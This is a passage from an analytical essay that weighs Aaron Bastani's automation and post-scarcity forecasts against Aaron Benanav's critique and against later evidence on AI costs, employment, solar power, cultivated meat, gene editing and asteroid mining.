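Factories shed workers in the later period, even though productivity grew only about half as fast as before. If output had kept growing at 5.9% a year, employment would have risen by about 3.2% a year at the later rate of productivity growth. Faster productivity growth therefore cannot explain the lost jobs, though this calculation does not prove why output slowed.

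Other countries show the same pattern. German manufacturing productivity grew by 6.3% a year in the 1950s and 1960s but by 2.4% a year after 2000, even though German and Japanese firms use about 60% more robots per worker than American ones. Official figures for the United States look better partly because statisticians count a faster computer as more computers. Even so, American factories produced less per hour of work in 2017 than in 2010.

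Benanav traces the slowdown to overcapacity, an explanation he takes from the historian Robert Brenner. After the Second World War, one country after another built the same industries and sold into the same markets. Prices fell, then profits, then investment. World manufacturing output grew by 7.1% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, by 3.0% between 1980 and 2007, and by 1.6% from the 2008 crisis to 2014. Services employ 74% of workers in rich countries but have not replaced manufacturing as a source of growth. In France, service productivity rose by only 0.6% a year between 2001 and 2017. Benanav argues that the result is under-employment, in which people take insecure and badly paid work because they cannot afford to be unemployed.

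He accepts that technology can destroy jobs on a huge scale. Farming employed 47% of Italian workers in 1950 and under 5% by 2010, after fertilisers, new crops and machinery transformed it. He thinks robots could also eliminate many jobs in clothing and electronics assembly, but that this would be a secondary cause of weak demand for labour.

If Benanav is right, the automation crisis had not begun when Bastani described it. But Benanav himself says that past failures do not prove the predictions will always be wrong. Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) pressed this point, objecting that nobody can predict a technology's spread from historical trends and that Benanav dwells too much on manufacturing. Benanav's figures therefore weaken Bastani's timetable more than his claim about what machines could eventually do. *Android paranoia*, a Radical Philosophy review of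 Benanav's book, suggests that left-wing talk of automation is often as much a provocation as a prediction. That defence helps Bastani's slogan, but his book also gives dates and job figures, which should be judged as predictions. Bastani does not seem to have replied to Benanav in detail.

### Post-scarcity without full automation

Benanav's more fundamental disagreement with Bastani is about whether technology or the kind of society people want should come first. Bastani begins with abundant technology and asks what politics it needs. In *Necessity and Freedom*, a chapter of the 2020 book, Benanav begins with a world in which everyone has the health care, education and support to develop their abilities, and then asks what technical changes it would require. People would share the necessary work, such as collecting rubbish and minding children, and have the rest of their time free. He finds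 this idea in Thomas More, Marx and the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, whose versions did not depend on full automation. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois thought that "three to six hours" of necessary work per person (presumably a day) would be enough.

In an interview with Amelia Horgan of the think tank Common Wealth, Benanav defined post-scarcity as security, meaning a floor under everyone's living standards so that nobody has to worry about survival. He also called the idea of making work playful "a total dead end", whereas Bastani expects work to become more like play. Benanav thinks people will willingly do dull but necessary jobs if they control how they do them and believe the jobs matter.

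This alternative weakens Bastani's argument that communism had to wait for the Third Disruption, but it has a difficulty that Bastani's plan mostly avoids. Benanav wants to replace private property and monetary exchange with planned co-operation, so he fully faces the old question of how planners would manage without prices. He accepts that Soviet-style central planning was irrational and wasteful, and looks to democratic associations instead. Bastani's political programme is stronger than his forecast in this respect, because universal basic services would provide much of the same security whether or not robots arrive, while keeping markets for other goods.

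### Benanav after ChatGPT

Benanav has restated his case twice since generative AI appeared. In *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT* (2023), he criticised a paper by OpenAI researchers for repeating the method of Frey and Osborne's 2013 study. Both studies asked experts which tasks a machine could do in principle and inferred which jobs were at risk, ignoring how workplaces differ. In the 2010s, for example, Volkswagen added robots to its assembly lines while Toyota removed them. Benanav could name only a few occupations that machines had abolished outright, such as lift operator.

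He also noted that around 60% of the job categories of the late 2010s had not existed in 1940. That seems to contradict Bastani's figure that 80% of today's occupations are at least a century old. The two figures are probably based on different categories, since a web designer has a new job title but could count as a kind of designer. Bastani's argument that new jobs won't replace old ones therefore depends heavily on how broadly he defines job categories.

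In *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (2025), Benanav argued that investors were betting on a revolution in services, the sector where productivity had lagged. To repay them, rich economies would need productivity growth like that of Japan or China during their rapid catch-up. He expected the bubble to burst, and thought AI would mostly make jobs less skilled and more closely watched. He based this partly on the claim that neural networks fail at basic reasoning and cannot generalise beyond their training data. Later models have made that claim outdated, including in mathematics, which he had told Horgan was a particular weakness.

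His economic argument does not depend on it. A capable system still has to fit into hospitals, schools and shops before it changes economy-wide figures, and employers decide what to use it for. Those figures may have begun to change. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the automation theorists Benanav criticises, put American productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7%. By Benanav's identity, if that rate lasted, employment would rise only if output grew by more than 2.7% a year.

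## Bastani on AI from 2019 to 2026, and how the book's forecasts stand

Bastani based his 2019 forecasts on many AI systems that were each good at one thing. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could attempt almost any task involving text, and its release made the future of work a common subject of debate. Since then, Bastani has made many of his comments about AI while interviewing other people, so his own views often appear as asides.

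### AGI and machine rule in 2019

Bastani was defending asteroid mining when he told Exeposé that AGI is always twenty years away. He said twenty years is "just long enough for you to no longer be an authority". He thought forecasters overestimate short-term change and underestimate long-term change, and he used AGI as his example of the first mistake.

That summer he was also reading about the dangers of AI, including *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who argues that a machine far cleverer than people could escape their control, and *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. The interview does not include his opinion of either book. When he warned of "species wipe-out" in the same conversation, he was talking about climate change and the other crises in his own book.

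In June 2019, during Novara's own interview about the book, a viewer asked whether AI would replace government. Bastani's answer, transcribed in Xenogothic's blog post *AGI*, made a point he credited to Paul Mason. For 35 years, he said, governments had asked whether they could do something and accepted that "the Market" said no. "How is that any different to a machine?" he asked. He thought a fixed set of rules was taking decisions away from people, so a form of machine control already existed.

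This answer turns a question about AI into one about democracy. It does not address Bostrom's worry that a machine might take power against everyone's wishes, including its owners'. It also seems to conflict with the book, in which markets survive the transition. Presumably Bastani objects to governments that treat market results as final, not to markets themselves. The blogger noticed another difficulty. If government is already partly automatic, socialists would have to undo that while automating everything else.

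### Interviews since ChatGPT

In August 2023 Bastani appeared on TRIGGERnometry, a British interview show hosted by the comedians Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster. The last topic before the closing question, "AI, Automation and the Future of Jobs", took about six and a half minutes.

Bastani's conversation with Karen Hao is much more informative. Hao, an American journalist who trained as an engineer, had just published *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI. Novara Media released the interview on 29 June 2025 as *Silicon Valley Insider Exposes Cult-Like AI Companies*. Coconote's machine transcript of it, *AI Industry and Society Impact*, has no speaker labels, but it is usually clear from context who is talking.

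On AGI, Bastani said that a machine able to increase its own intelligence was "more plausible" than a sentient one. He called the optimists "boosters" and the pessimists "doomers". He did not give his own estimate of when AGI might arrive or whether it might kill people.

He was more definite about investment in AI, which reminded him of the tulip mania in seventeenth-century Holland. The internet companies of the late 1990s were overvalued, he said, but moving shops online was at least a plausible business. He could make sense of spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI only if the first company to succeed would get a monopoly on "the most transformational technology since the steam engine". Hao thought conviction mattered as much as profit, because many people in the industry sincerely believe they can recreate human intelligence. She added that OpenAI offers investors a fallback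 if it doesn't reach AGI, since it might still automate enough tasks for employers to buy its software instead of hiring staff.

Bastani's monopoly explanation fits the economics of his book, though he did not make the connection. An AI model is another product that is expensive to design and cheap to copy, so an investor needs some way to keep rivals out. In 2019 he expected abundance to overcome such barriers eventually, but in 2025 he talked about companies building them.

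The two also discussed nationalisation. Hao compared the AI companies to the East India Company, which conquered much of India before the British state took over, and suggested that President Trump hoped to absorb them in a similar way. Bastani offered the possible retort that, as a socialist, he "kind of" liked the idea of the federal government owning 51% of OpenAI, Tesla and Meta. He said this partly to prompt his guest, so it shows sympathy for public ownership more than a worked-out policy. Hao replied that she objected to the government's purpose. She said it was leaving the companies unregulated in the hope of inheriting whatever they acquired.

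Her answer shows a gap in the 2015 demand for "common ownership of that which is automated". A state with 51% of the shares could use the technology for war or surveillance without giving citizens a say in it or a share of the proceeds. The book's worker-owned firms and universal services are partly meant to prevent this, but neither obviously suits a company that needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of computers.

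Bastani's view on energy moved closer to that of his critics. In the book he had cited Britain's falling energy use, and reviewers had objected that Britain had moved its factories abroad. He told Hao that the levelling-off of Western emissions was a good story and that he had "kind of bought it". He added that Britain had stopped making things and East Asia now made them. He also complained that British politicians welcomed data centres without asking what taxpayers would get in return, since data centres need few staff once built and use a lot of power and water. Hao cited a McKinsey projection that within five years AI computing would add 0.5 to 1.2 times Britain's annual energy consumption to world demand.

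Hao's reporting is also relevant to the words "fully automated", because the systems that Bastani expected to replace labour depended on a good deal of it, much of it badly paid and out of sight. She met Kenyan workers who earned a few dollars an hour sorting descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. In Colombia she met a Venezuelan refugee who labelled data for AI companies and set an alarm to wake her whenever a task appeared at night.

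Two later interviews show which questions about AI have interested Bastani since, although their published descriptions give only the subjects. In *Democracy Is Under Massive Threat From AI*, released by Novara Media on 13 October 2025, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed AGI, the distribution of power and whether democracy could cope. MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2026 Bastani spoke to Hao again for Novara Media's *AI Billionaires Want to Control Every Aspect of Your Life*. According to the Audible listing, they also discussed AI's effect on the economy and resistance to the companies.

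In its introduction to *Cory Doctorow on the Big AI Lie* (2026), Novara Media said it takes seriously the claims that AI will take everyone's jobs and might kill us all. Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and activist, thinks that repeating such claims helps technology companies sell overpriced shares. Michael Walker hosted the episode while Bastani was on paternity leave, so the introduction is evidence of Novara's position but not direct evidence of Bastani's.

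### The slogan in the argument over AI

By this time other people were using "fully automated luxury communism" as a name for the best outcome AI could bring. In January 2023 Serena Smith asked ChatGPT to write the introduction to an article for the magazine Dazed, *Would it really be so bad if AI took our jobs?* (Smith 2023), and printed the result. ChatGPT used the phrase for a utopia in which machines do all the work and people are free for leisure and creativity. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* uses it in much the same way, as the opposite of the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Neither passage mentions ownership of the machines, which was half of Bastani's original demand.

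Bastani and Zoltan Istvan mainly debated ownership at HowTheLightGetsIn, a London festival, on 20 September 2025. Istvan, an American transhumanist who wants people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, was running for governor of California. According to the festival's listing for the debate, titled *The Fight for the AI Economy*, Goldman Sachs had found two-thirds of jobs to be "under threat". The bank's claim was much weaker. In 2023 it estimated that about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some degree of automation.

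Istvan (2025), in *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI*, agreed with Bastani that machines would take over nearly all work and that capitalism would probably dissolve into something more collective. But he wanted to keep capitalism for as long as possible because it rewards the people who take risks and build the technology. He wrote that Bastani wants to "leap straight" to the end of this process. This opponent's summary does not match the book, which proposes gradually expanding public and co-operative ownership while markets continue to operate.

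Istvan thinks private ownership produces abundance in the meantime, whereas Bastani thinks it also holds abundance back through patents and monopolies. Waiting also leaves unexplained why the owners would give way later, an objection left-wing reviewers had already raised against Bastani. If machines do most of the work by then, workers could no longer pressure owners by striking. Istvan's case therefore depends on capitalism dissolving by itself or on a government still strong enough to tax its richest companies.

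Meanwhile, the left was arguing over whether it had failed to take AI seriously. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing language models as "autocomplete" because the models work by predicting the next word. Kagan-Kans argued that how the models work does not settle what they can do. Kagan-Kans also found it odd to believe both that employers are determined to replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work. The article named Bastani as an exception, one of the few on the left to think about a distant future with such technology.

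The evidence for that was the 2019 book and Bastani's 2015 call for a working week of 10 or 12 hours, both from before ChatGPT. His 2025 comparison with tulips sounds closer to the people Kagan-Kans was criticising. But a technology can be important and its shares overpriced, as happened with railways in the 1840s. Varoufakis (2026), the former Greek finance minister, said in *Can we escape AI slavery?* that AI is both a bubble and a real advance. Bastani's remarks to Hao fit that view fairly well.

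In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, a reply to Kagan-Kans published by Aftermath, Gita Jackson called Bastani's idea "incredibly optimistic" and said that AI companies were instead creating the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city under corporate rule. Jackson's example was Uber and Lyft, whose technology was supposed to bring convenience but left people working more. Jackson also wrote that Bastani "does not appear to be on board with generative AI", without quoting him. Bastani's complaints to Hao only partly support that claim, because they were about investment, energy and ownership.

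Jackson's technical case is weak. Jackson argued partly that language models cannot reason, citing their trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" as proof, but newer models had already overcome that problem. The political case is stronger because it does not depend on AI being useless. Brian Merchant, who reported Bastani's demand in 2015 and now criticizes the AI industry, told the Carnegie Endowment that most critics who call AI useless still take it seriously because managers are already using it to automate work.

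Some on the left would not want the technology even under public ownership. AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* accepts that parties could campaign to own AI publicly, but suggests that AI may be more like nuclear waste than nuclear energy. This challenges Bastani more directly than Jackson's argument does, because Bastani assumes that the machines are worth having and that the wrong people own them. To answer, he would need to say which uses of AI a socialist government would keep, and how it would pay for them without the investors he compares to tulip buyers.

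### AI, costs and jobs

Bastani's economics needs machine labour to become very cheap, and AI costs have moved in that direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. Bastani had relied on costs falling 30% with each doubling of production, and at that rate a 13-fold fall would take about seven doublings.

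This is the closest thing so far to "extreme supply", but it has not stopped companies from selling AI. They charge for the newest abilities while those from a year earlier become almost free. Each answer also uses some electricity and computer time, so there is a minimum price, even if it keeps falling.

A model that answers test questions cheaply cannot necessarily do a worker's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.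 Bastani's step from automating tasks to automating whole occupations is still the weak point in his argument, though scores this high make it look less far-fetched than it did in 2019.

Employment figures do not yet show the "peak human" that Bastani forecast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.3% in January 2026, low by historical standards. Its revised figures showed that employers added only 181,000 jobs in all of 2025, an increase of about 0.1%. Bastani would expect such weak hiring, but tariffs and lower immigration could also explain it.

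In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare the employment of younger and older workers across occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. If AI is the cause, it has so far made some of these occupations harder for young people to enter without reducing the employment of older workers. Benanav's view that chatbots will not take people's jobs now looks too confident, at least for beginners.

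Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, expects AI's overall effects to be modest. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Acemoglu estimates that companies can profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term and that AI will add 1% or 1.5% to GDP. The 5% figure depends on the cost of automation, so price falls as large as those Epoch describes could raise it, but it would have to rise enormously to bring about the end of the society of jobs.

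The book's examples have turned out unevenly. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is still a small share of the market, equal to roughly 0.2% of Uber's weekly trips. Uber reported 3.5 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week.

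Checkout-free shops have not yet replaced cashiers on a large scale. In 2024 Amazon began removing its checkout-free system from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States. Radiologists are in greater demand than before, although the 15-second MRI reader Bastani described seemed to threaten their jobs. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Faster reading may encourage doctors to order more scans.

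### Energy, food, medicine and asteroids

Solar power has done best of the other technologies. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, to 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Storage, which Bastani saw as the main difficulty, is also getting cheaper. BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down 8% in a year. But solar panels still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, and carbon emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. Bastani was right about the price, but a low price has not been enough to bring emissions down quickly, as his critics said it would not be.

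Cultivated meat is well behind Bastani's forecast that lab-grown beef would undercut the cheapest barbecue meat by about 2029. Singapore allowed the sale of cultivated meat in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024. The Good Food Institute, which promotes the industry, reported that annual investment fell from about $1.4 billion in 2021 to $139 million in 2024. The forecast still has time, but with so little investment it will probably fail.

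Gene editing has reached patients. In November 2023 British regulators approved Casgevy, the first medicine to use CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had taken about six months to design and make an editing treatment for a single baby with a rare metabolic disease. These are cures or near-cures for particular inherited illnesses. The "end of age-related and inherited illness altogether" is a far larger claim, and most diseases of old age do not come from one faulty gene that doctors could correct.

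Asteroid mining has barely begun. Bastani argued in 2019 that we had already done the hardest part, escaping the Earth's gravity, and he told Exeposé that he would rule nothing out unless it broke the laws of physics. NASA's OSIRIS-REx delivered the largest asteroid sample so far, 121.6 grams, in 2023. The mission cost about $1.2 billion, or nearly $10 million a gram, although it was designed for science and not to keep costs low. AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, launched a small scouting probe in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it. NASA's probe to the asteroid 16 Psyche, Bastani's main example, should arrive in 2029 to study it, but carries no mining equipment.

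Physics does not rule out asteroid mining, so Bastani may still be right in the long run. But his book's argument depends on the metal arriving before shortages on Earth hold back everything else, and saying "when rather than if" does not show that it will. AI, which he had used as his example of a forecast that never comes true, has advanced much faster than asteroid mining.

### Who owns the cheaper goods

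Cheaper production is only half of what the book requires, and there has been much less progress on the other half. Solar panels illustrate the gap. Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that prices fell below cost, and LONGi, one of the largest, lost 8.6 billion yuan in 2024. This looks like extreme supply in a physical good, with too much output for anyone to profit. Households around the world got cheap panels, but in 2025 the Chinese government moved to limit the abundance, telling the industry to stop cutting prices and close outdated plants. Benanav would call the same events overcapacity, and they fit his account at least as well as Bastani's.

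Casgevy's American list price is $2.2 million per patient. Bastani would blame patents, and they probably contribute. But doctors also have to remove each patient's cells, have them edited in a laboratory and give chemotherapy before returning them, so a good part of the cost would remain without the patents. Under the book's idea of universal services, a public health service could still share that cost among taxpayers, as the National Health Service, founded in 1948, now does in England.

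In AI, cheap copies and private ownership exist side by side. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Bastani told Hao that DeepSeek had weakened the assumption that progress always needs more computing power. Hao agreed that it had shown how to get similar results with far less, but said American companies kept to the expensive method partly because it shut out competitors. Published weights give people access to a model but no control over the data centres or what the next model is for, and a worker who loses her job to a model is no better off because her employer got it for free.
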